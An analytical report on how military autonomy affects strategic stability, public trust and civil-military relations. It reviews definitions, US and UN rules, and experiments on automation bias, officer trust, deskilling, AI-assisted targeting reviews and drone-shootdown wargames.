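# How military autonomy affects strategic stability, public trust and civil-military relations

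## What do the terms and the three claims mean?

Military autonomy is the ability of a machine or program in military use to carry out a task without continuous human direction. Tasks range from harmless ones, such as holding an aircraft level, to grave ones, such as choosing whom to attack, and armed forces are delegating more of the grave ones. Much of the debate is about whether autonomous weapons hit the right people on the battlefield and whether their use is lawful. Critics also claim that less human involvement has three effects beyond the battlefield: it makes war between states more likely or harder to contain, erodes public trust in armed forces, and upsets relations among a country's military, government and society. Others argue the opposite of each claim, and people on both sides often use the same words to mean different things.

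### Weapons, software and vehicles

The most troublesome term is "autonomous weapon". Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means. In this report, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This follows the US Department of Defense's wording, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the standard view among states, the Red Cross and many scholars. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, a human target or even electronics. Missile interceptors, missiles that home in on enemy radar, and landmines have met it for decades. The Phalanx gun, fitted to many warships, is one example. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds incoming missiles by radar and fires at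 them without anyone approving the shot.

Some governments define autonomy differently. British doctrine of 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served that purpose. In 2026 a UN expert group settled on wording close to the American definition but limited to lethal systems, meaning those able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find even this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. Claims that autonomous weapons "do not exist yet", or that they have existed since the landmine, may therefore reflect only the speaker's choice of definition.

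A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces used the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, to assess intelligence and plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran.

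An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with nobody on board, whether a person or software steers it. A familiar example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, an armed aircraft that a crew flies from a ground station. News reports often count uncrewed systems as autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association, for instance, listed the prototype ship Sea Hunter, which can cross open sea for months without a crew, among the autonomous weapon systems that the US Navy was testing. Sea Hunter is uncrewed, but it would be an autonomous weapon only if it could choose and attack a target by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations also draws the line at independent target selection, which excludes ordinary drones and loitering munitions that circle until the right moment to strike a target a person has already picked.

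People also describe human involvement by its place in a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only supervise the weapon and stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. The American definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator can supervise and override, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous.

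### Two ways of taking people out

"Less human involvement" can mean that people are removed from danger, because nobody is on board, or that they are removed from the decision, because nobody decides on the individual attack. Either can happen without the other.

| | A person decides on each attack | The machine selects and attacks once activated |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew on board** | Fighter jet whose pilot picks the target | Warship with its Phalanx gun on automatic |
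| **Nobody on board** | Reaper, with its crew at a ground station | Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area and dives on radars it detects |

Most real-world evidence about uncrewed warfare comes from comparing remotely piloted drones, such as the Reaper, with fighter jets. The drone takes the pilot out of danger, but a person still makes the decision to attack. If governments turned out to use force more readily when they have Reapers, the finding would plausibly extend to the Harpy to the extent that the absence of a crew explains it, since the Harpy has no crew to lose either. The finding would not show what happens when software misidentifies a target, when two autonomous systems react to each other, or when no operator is there to hesitate, refuse or testify afterwards. Studying those effects requires comparing the Harpy with the Reaper, or the warship's automatic gun with one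 that waits for an order.

The Phalanx also shows that people can be removed from a decision without being removed from the vehicle or from danger. Its crew stays within range of the incoming missile and lets the system decide because people react too slowly.

Decision-support systems formally belong in the left-hand column, because a person decides. But they may differ little in practice from systems in the right-hand column if that person has a few seconds for each target and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt.

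### The claim about war

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals, above all nuclear-armed ones, see no advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Two nuclear powers can skirmish along a border for years and remain strategically stable, as long as neither thinks it would do better by launching an all-out attack first. Stability between nuclear powers depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

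Escalation is an increase in the violence or extent of a conflict, and its forms differ in what the actor intended. If a government wants to widen a fight and shoots down a rival's uncrewed aircraft patrolling near its coast, the escalation is deliberate. If the government fires believing that nobody goes to war over an empty aircraft, but the rival relies on that aircraft to warn of nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent, because the government meant to fire but did not know it was crossing a line. If an air-defence battery misidentifies the aircraft as a missile and fires on its own, the escalation is accidental, as it is when it results from other mistakes, malfunctions or unauthorised acts.

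The claim that autonomy endangers stability rests on two causal arguments. The first is that a government that can fight with fewer of its own people at risk finds force politically easier to use. It then uses force in disputes it would otherwise have left alone, and each use against a serious rival is another occasion for a larger war. The second is that software on both sides identifies and attacks targets faster than people can deliberate, so officers lose the time in which they might have noticed an error or sent a reassuring signal. More incidents then turn into inadvertent or accidental escalation. Hiebert refers to this second argument when he warns of military decisions moving beyond human cognition and of a spiral of accidents and miscalculations.

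Politicians tend to confuse taking humans out of the decision to kill with taking soldiers out of danger. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego argued that taking humans out of that decision makes killing easier and therefore makes going to war easier. The last step needs separate support, because a leader who holds back for fear of casualties gains little from a machine that chooses targets if just as many soldiers are within range of the enemy.

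The rival claim rests on the same facts. A destroyed machine leaves no dead crew to avenge, so a government can let an incident pass. Better sensors and quicker analysis may give leaders more warning and more time to think. Machines also do not fire out of fear. These arguments do not strictly contradict the critics', because states might use force more often while each use became less likely to escalate. The empirical question would then be which effect is larger.

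### The claim about trust

Writers on this subject use "trust" for at least three attitudes. Approval of a weapon is the view that armed forces should have it or use it. Confidence in a weapon is the belief that it works, which is close to what the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines as reliability, "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Confidence in the armed forces is an attitude towards an institution and the people who run it. Someone can hold one of these attitudes without the others, as when a voter wants a weapon banned because it works so well, or a soldier approves of a weapon in principle but doesn't trust it enough to stand next to it.

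Critics argue that when a machine chooses whom to kill and kills the wrong people, nobody in particular seems answerable, so the public comes to disapprove of the weapon and then of the forces that use it. President Trump's memorandum presses for faster adoption, but it also supplies a premise for this argument. It describes the US military as one of the most trusted institutions in American life and traces that trust to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". If he is right, a weapon that weakens accountability puts trust in the military at risk.

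Defenders of autonomy expect people to judge by results, so confidence should hold or rise if the weapons lose fewer of a country's own soldiers and kill fewer bystanders. The memorandum accordingly promises precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The weakest step in the critics' argument is the last one, from disliking the weapons to losing confidence in the institution that uses them. Surveys showing that people dislike autonomous weapons measure approval, and people disapprove of many things an institution does without losing confidence in it.

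### The claim about civil-military relations

Civil-military relations are the relations among a country's armed forces, its government and its society. The government and the armed forces are connected through civilian control, which is the authority of a lawful civilian government over the use of the armed forces. Society and the armed forces are connected through recruitment, casualties and public regard for soldiers. Society and the government are connected through elections, taxes and consent to war.

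Critics argue that military autonomy weakens more than one of the ties between the public, the government and the armed forces. When a war needs fewer soldiers, fewer families have someone in it, so voters pay less attention and hold the government less accountable. Fewer people are also needed to pull triggers, so fewer could refuse an unlawful order, including an order to fire on their own society. A small group at the top could then use force that a conscript army would have resisted using. Private firms that supply the software add a further complication, since they belong to none of these three groups and may have some control over what the armed forces can do.

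The rival claim is that machines tighten civilian control, because software does not plot coups, keeps records, and does only what its operators order unless it malfunctions. Some leaders in China may see it this way. Hiebert reports a study of thousands of procurement requests by the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, in which researchers at Georgetown University suggest that political leaders' distrust of their own officers is part of the motive for automation. Purges have removed more than half of the top officers since 2022.

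If so, both camps may be describing the same mechanism. A force that cannot disobey is a safeguard when the danger is a disloyal general, but a threat when the danger is the ruler. The claim can therefore be tested only for a specific country, or at least a specific kind of government.

### What is in use in late 2026

Older types of autonomous weapons, such as interceptors, radar-seeking missiles and mines, are routine equipment. Among newer technologies, remotely operated drones and decision-support software have the best-documented combat record. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. According to published accounts, this large-scale automation was decision support. Weapons that use AI to pick their own targets across a wide area are harder to count. Hiebert calls Ukraine a laboratory for robot combat,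 and the Georgetown researchers found the Chinese military prototyping systems that identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, but a prototype or purchase request is weak evidence that a weapon is in service.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining an internal memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The officials in charge wrote that the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not pass legislation, which raises a small question of civilian control.

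### The rules

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Talks have gone on for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In October 2026, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer raised hopes by proposing to negotiate a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) saw a UN resolution that 163 countries backed that month as a sign of broad political support for controls.

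The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding text or are open to negotiating one. Voluntary commitments are faring no better. Hiebert notes that only 35 of 85 countries signed the latest declaration from the summits on responsible military AI, and that the United States, China and Russia did not sign.

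The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) credits the United States as the first country to publish so detailed a policy, but objects to some of the revised definitions. The central requirement on the Department of Defense's list is that the design of a weapon leaves the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care.

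According to Lawfare, the directive sets out when a system is autonomous enough to need an extra senior review before development. Many people, including some inside the department, wrongly believe that it bans certain weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told the publication in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review.

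The 2023 version probably still stands. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued one. In November, Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 text as the American definition. The order also called for a classified annex, so some current guidance may be secret.

The known text of the directive does not require a human in the loop either. A defence official told NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, but this is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers weapons able to attack "without further operator input after activation". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive left open whether a soldier should make the final decision or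 only oversee the weapon.

Other governments use phrases that are no more exact. The Australian Army's The Cove cites "appropriate human oversight" in Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO, and counts 42 states that favour "meaningful human control". In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft does not specify what that judgment would consist of. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reported that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October. The same month, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines, according to Eisner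 (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

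## How much does a person in the loop decide?

A person can approve every attack without exercising the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the American directive requires. Approval only takes the press of a button, but to judge an attack, an officer has to look at the evidence, form a view and be ready to refuse. An officer who approves forty proposals in an hour may have judged very few of them.

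All three claims depend on this difference. A person in the loop slows escalation only if that person might notice an error. An officer can answer to the public for a strike only to the extent that they chose it. Soldiers' ability to refuse an unlawful order is a safeguard only if they know what they are approving.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Suppose an air-defence operator sees a symbol labelled "missile" on a screen. Software has already detected an object, estimated its speed and path, compared these with stored profiles and picked the label. The operator could check the label against flight plans or call headquarters, but checking takes time, the label is usually right, and a slow response to a real missile could be fatal. After enough correct labels, the operator stops checking and misses the first wrong one. This is automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026),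 in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Better software doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more of them when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a motive besides saving effort. In "moral buffering", people let a machine make a hard choice because it then seems to carry part of the blame.

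The standard military case is a pair of friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame the Patriot's automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an automated aid made the first error, and people were less likely to catch it because established practice was to default to the automated settings. Human and machine failures then compounded each other.

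On that account, the Patriot case is not a pure example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator who trusts a machine too much from an organisation that instructs its operators to do so through its procedures. If the procedures are at fault, a more sceptical operator would have to depart from them to avoid the accident, and the senior officers who set them are the ones who need to fix them.

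The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Distrust of the machine contributed to these deaths, although more of it might have saved the airmen in 2003. Crews need trust that matches how reliable the system is, which researchers call calibrated trust.

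### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was extensively tested or still in training, and whether its opinion was right or wrong.

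Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to overrate what they know. The results fit that prediction. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

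Switching is only a rough measure of bias, since a person who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. The expert end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background, where the highest score was close to 0.9.

Kahn and colleagues addressed the first problem by giving the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To isolate automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye, and counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Members of the public did so in 9.0% of the rounds with AI advice and cadets in 3.9%, whether or not the advice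 was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public sample, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so part of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. But the difference in bias between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. They suspect West Point's training explains it but acknowledge they can't prove this. The academy's selection of students could also explain it, as could the three more years of public exposure to AI before the cadets took the test.

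The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, and whether it was human made little difference to them. This suggests that they were paying attention to the right thing. The young people in the public sample hardly reacted to either factor.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that undue distrust was far more common than undue trust. But the analysis contains 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the algorithm confirms it hasn't rejected its advice, so the true rate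 of aversion is probably much lower.

In 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to kill. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot, using a mouse to control a simulated remote weapon. Some films carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees chose correctly. In one set of films, they chose wrongly much more often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help.

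With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Still, people who could see the target seem to have relied mainly on what they saw. An officer reviewing a target that software has identified from several databases may have no comparable visual evidence.

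### Which systems officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what would make officers trust a system. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the services draw their generals and admirals. In a summary for the Modern War Institute, he says that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 answers, and that the sample doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

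Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much average trust moved when one feature changed.

| Change in the imagined system | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of the lowest (0 to 2) | −0.31 |
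| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did whether allies or adversaries had also adopted it. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes. Even so, fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale. The highest civilian toll lowered the average to 0.47.

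Lushenko takes the results as evidence against the view that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, and applies them to AI that advises on strategy. Both steps are open to doubt. An officer who says he distrusts full autonomy may still approve everything a supervised system proposes. And the scenarios describe a technology used in a war, including the number of soldiers it saves, rather than an AI advising in a crisis meeting. The finding about autonomy could even be a reason for concern, because if officers trust a system more when a person shares control of it, adding a person who merely presses the button may raise their trust without making the system safer.

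Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers had and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. This fits poorly with the wariness of cadets at West Point, although the West Point study measured behaviour rather than attitudes.

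### Whether judgment wears away

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show what years of working with AI do to an officer. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that reliance on AI could erode military judgment.

The general argument is that judgment is a skill people keep by using it. The Cove describes officers who let AI frame problems and generate options, and whose work gradually shifts from thinking to supervising outputs. Dobos and colleagues discuss the same worry about ethical decisions under the name "moral deskilling". Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, adds that AI produces plausible plans so easily that they hide the points where someone has to choose between priorities. He argues that the scarce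 resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no. If these writers are right, the person in the loop becomes a weaker check over time even if nobody changes the rules, because an officer who can no longer do the analysis unaided is less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

Adding a second reviewer may not fix this. Wide use of language models can make their users think more alike, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described in Defense One (2026). Two officers who prepared with the same model might then overlook the same mistake.

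The measured evidence for loss of skill comes mostly from civilian work, and it is mixed. One influential study, which a Just Security article cites as a warning for intelligence analysts and diplomats, concerns doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study simply compared two three-month periods, one before the change and one after, so a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

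A newer and larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same thing. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least five millimetres was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but their results after its removal were not statistically different from their results before it, so they showed neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning.

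Studies of problem-solving are closer to staff work than studies of spotting growths on a screen. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. This could partly reflect who asks for help, but the researchers link the weaker learning to help that displaced people's own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users with ties to elite competitions, some of which forbid AI. The results suggest that the harm to skill depends on whether people use AI in place of their own effort. An army could have officers plan and pick targets without AI often enough to keep the skill, though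 this would use up some of the time that the software saves.

### A thousand targets in a day

It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the roughly 1,000 American strikes on the first day of the war with Iran. A journalist who wrote a book on Maven said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the US command in the region had confirmed using AI tools but had not named the Maven Smart System. The journalist had identified that system through separate reporting, and pointed out that AI was not necessarily the reason for the high number of strikes.

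How carefully 1,000 targets can be checked in 24 hours depends partly on how many teams share the work, so the figure alone does not prove that the checks were inadequate. One team reviewing the targets in turn, without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each, enough to read a summary and glance at an image. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each target, and a reviewer might also consult a second source or question an analyst.

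The known staffing figures give some cause for concern. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. At 1,000 targets a day, twenty people on duty around the clock could give each target 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give it 48 hours. Much of the larger cell's work was presumably searching and copying, which software does better, but some of the people doing it might also have noticed that something was wrong. The campaign against Iran may have had far more than twenty reviewers.

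The first day may also be a poor test of how carefully people review targets, because planners could have selected and checked many of that day's targets well before the war. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces run out of prepared targets and commanders start demanding new ones. If so, hasty review is more likely in the third week, even though the daily total may be lower by then.

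Better evidence would start with a log of how long reviewers spent on each target, because an average of 29 minutes could hide hundreds of approvals that took less than one. Outsiders' estimates of review time are unreliable. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each suspect proposed by Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. A useful log would therefore also record the level of certainty required.

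The rejection rate would show whether reviewers ever reject a target, but it is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. If reviewers reject 1% of proposals, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and the reviewers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are correct, 40 wrong targets get through. An armed force could directly measure how many wrong targets its reviewers catch by slipping known false ones into the queue during exercises.

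Reviewers also need independent evidence, such as recent imagery or a report that did not pass through the same software. Someone who sees only the machine's summary can check it for consistency but cannot tell whether it is true, even with more time. A second source would not help if it drew on the same outdated database.

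## Do uncrewed weapons make force easier to use?

Careful review of targets can reduce mistakes only once the fighting has begun. It does not show whether governments start fights more readily when they have no crew to lose. Most of the evidence on that question concerns remotely piloted drones.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, thinks that drones lead governments into more confrontations, but that a government that loses a drone retaliates less than one that loses a crew. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), a write-up of a talk he gave in February, reports that he calls the first effect, which raises the risk of war, the moral hazard effect, and the second, which lowers it, the escalation control effect.

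### Reasons to attack and reasons to hold back

First, uncrewed weapons can make an attack worthwhile by reducing the losses a government expects. Suppose a government values a disputed island at 100 points, has a 60% chance of seizing it, and expects to lose the equivalent of 70 points in money, soldiers' lives and votes by trying. The expected gain is 60 points, so it does not attack. If machines replace some of the soldiers and the expected losses fall to 50, attacking becomes worthwhile, even though the island's value and the chance of seizing it are the same.

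Drones save money as well as lives. An MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million, while a similarly capable MQ-1 Predator drone costs just over $4 million. But in *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that leaders probably care more about saving lives. He cites research in which American presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

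The second effect is that losing an uncrewed aircraft should provoke weaker retaliation than losing a crewed one. A government may retaliate to change what happens next, for example to destroy the missile battery before it fires again or to protect its own reputation for standing firm. On this reasoning, the response should roughly match the harm, because too large a response invites a larger one back, and losing a machine is a small harm. A government may also retaliate out of anger, to avenge a wrong, and anger makes people accept more risk. The loss of a machine should provoke less anger than the death of a crew.

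A government can also lose a drone quietly, since the rival has no prisoner to put on trial. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev fell through. Lin-Greenberg says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone.

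### A shootdown in seven wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the second effect with experimental wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, from enlisted soldiers to a colonel, to seven teams. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for its commander.

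The scenario involved two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Dakastan, an American ally, has a border dispute with Katunia, and forces backed by Katunia keep attacking it. A Katunian missile then shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. Three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died. The table shows how many teams made each recommendation or raised each point.

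| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

All four drone teams responded. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, gave later drones a fighter escort and warned that it would answer the next shootdown with force. The other two flew new missions to show resolve. The teams that lost a crew accepted more risk but tried to limit the consequences. One chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another chose to hit hangars, hoping to avoid casualties.

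Contrary to Lin-Greenberg's theory, the drone teams talked about looking weak roughly as much as the other teams did. But they didn't want to punish Katunia or weaken its forces, so they looked for milder ways to show resolve. A government under the same pressure might run out of milder options after several shootdowns. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, and sooner from a country with few drones.

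Lin-Greenberg acknowledged in *Game of Drones* (2019) that seven games are too few for statistical analysis, but the split over strikes is hard to attribute to luck. If three of the seven teams would have struck whether they lost a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed games.

A more serious weakness is that the two versions differed in several ways. The MC-12 had people on board, who died, and it cost about four times as much as the Predator. The players also regarded the Predator as old and disposable, and one joked that Katunia was helping to retire it.

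Lin-Greenberg examined the role of deaths in a survey experiment with 158 American military officers. The officers read a similar scenario and chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. In the versions with a crewed aircraft, the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. So putting a person at risk seems to matter in itself. It is less clear how much of the restraint depends on the drone being cheap. One officer in the wargames said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or carrying out a strike.

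All the teams represented the United States, and nobody played Katunia. The players were military planners, not the elected politicians who would decide in a real crisis. The games therefore show what American officers might recommend first, but they provide little evidence about the moves that would follow.

The same restraint may encourage the other side to attack drones. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. Moral hazard can therefore lead one government to send more drones and the other to shoot at more of them.

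### Shootdowns outside the laboratory

Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 came close to repeating the same experiment. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a Russian pilot died. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Russian forces then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean. Russia also announced sanctions, moved to stop Russian tourism to Turkey and cancelled a visit by its foreign minister.

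The two incidents happened within weeks of each other and involved the same countries, but they differed in more than the presence of a pilot. The jet was Russia's second loss, it was worth more, and Moscow could hardly deny losing it. Those differences may explain some of the reaction. Russia and Turkey did not go to war even over the jet.

During the Cold War, the loss of an American military aircraft rarely led to war, even when it had a crew. The Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of them, crewed and uncrewed, outside combat zones. Washington generally refused to acknowledge the drones, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage. It often responded when it lost crews, but usually only with a strongly worded diplomatic note. A large mobilisation, like the one after North Korea killed 31 Americans on a reconnaissance plane in 1969, was exceptional. If few crewed incidents lead to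 serious escalation, replacing crewed aircraft with drones can prevent only a few escalations.

Iran shot down a US Navy drone in June 2019. There is no comparable case involving a crewed aircraft, but President Trump told reporters, "We had nobody in the drone," and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. By his own account, he called off a strike ten minutes before it was due because killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The drone cost $130 million, so his restraint did not depend on a low price. The case supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, but only narrowly, since American forces came within minutes of killing people over the loss of a drone.

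Recent Russian incursions into NATO airspace fit both halves of the theory. *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, published in September 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, describes a steady increase over 18 months in Russian drones, and occasionally stray Ukrainian ones, entering allied airspace. Dutch F-35 fighters shot down several drones in September 2025. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that month, allied aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. The drones came more often than the jets and were fired on more, but none of these incidents led to wider fighting.

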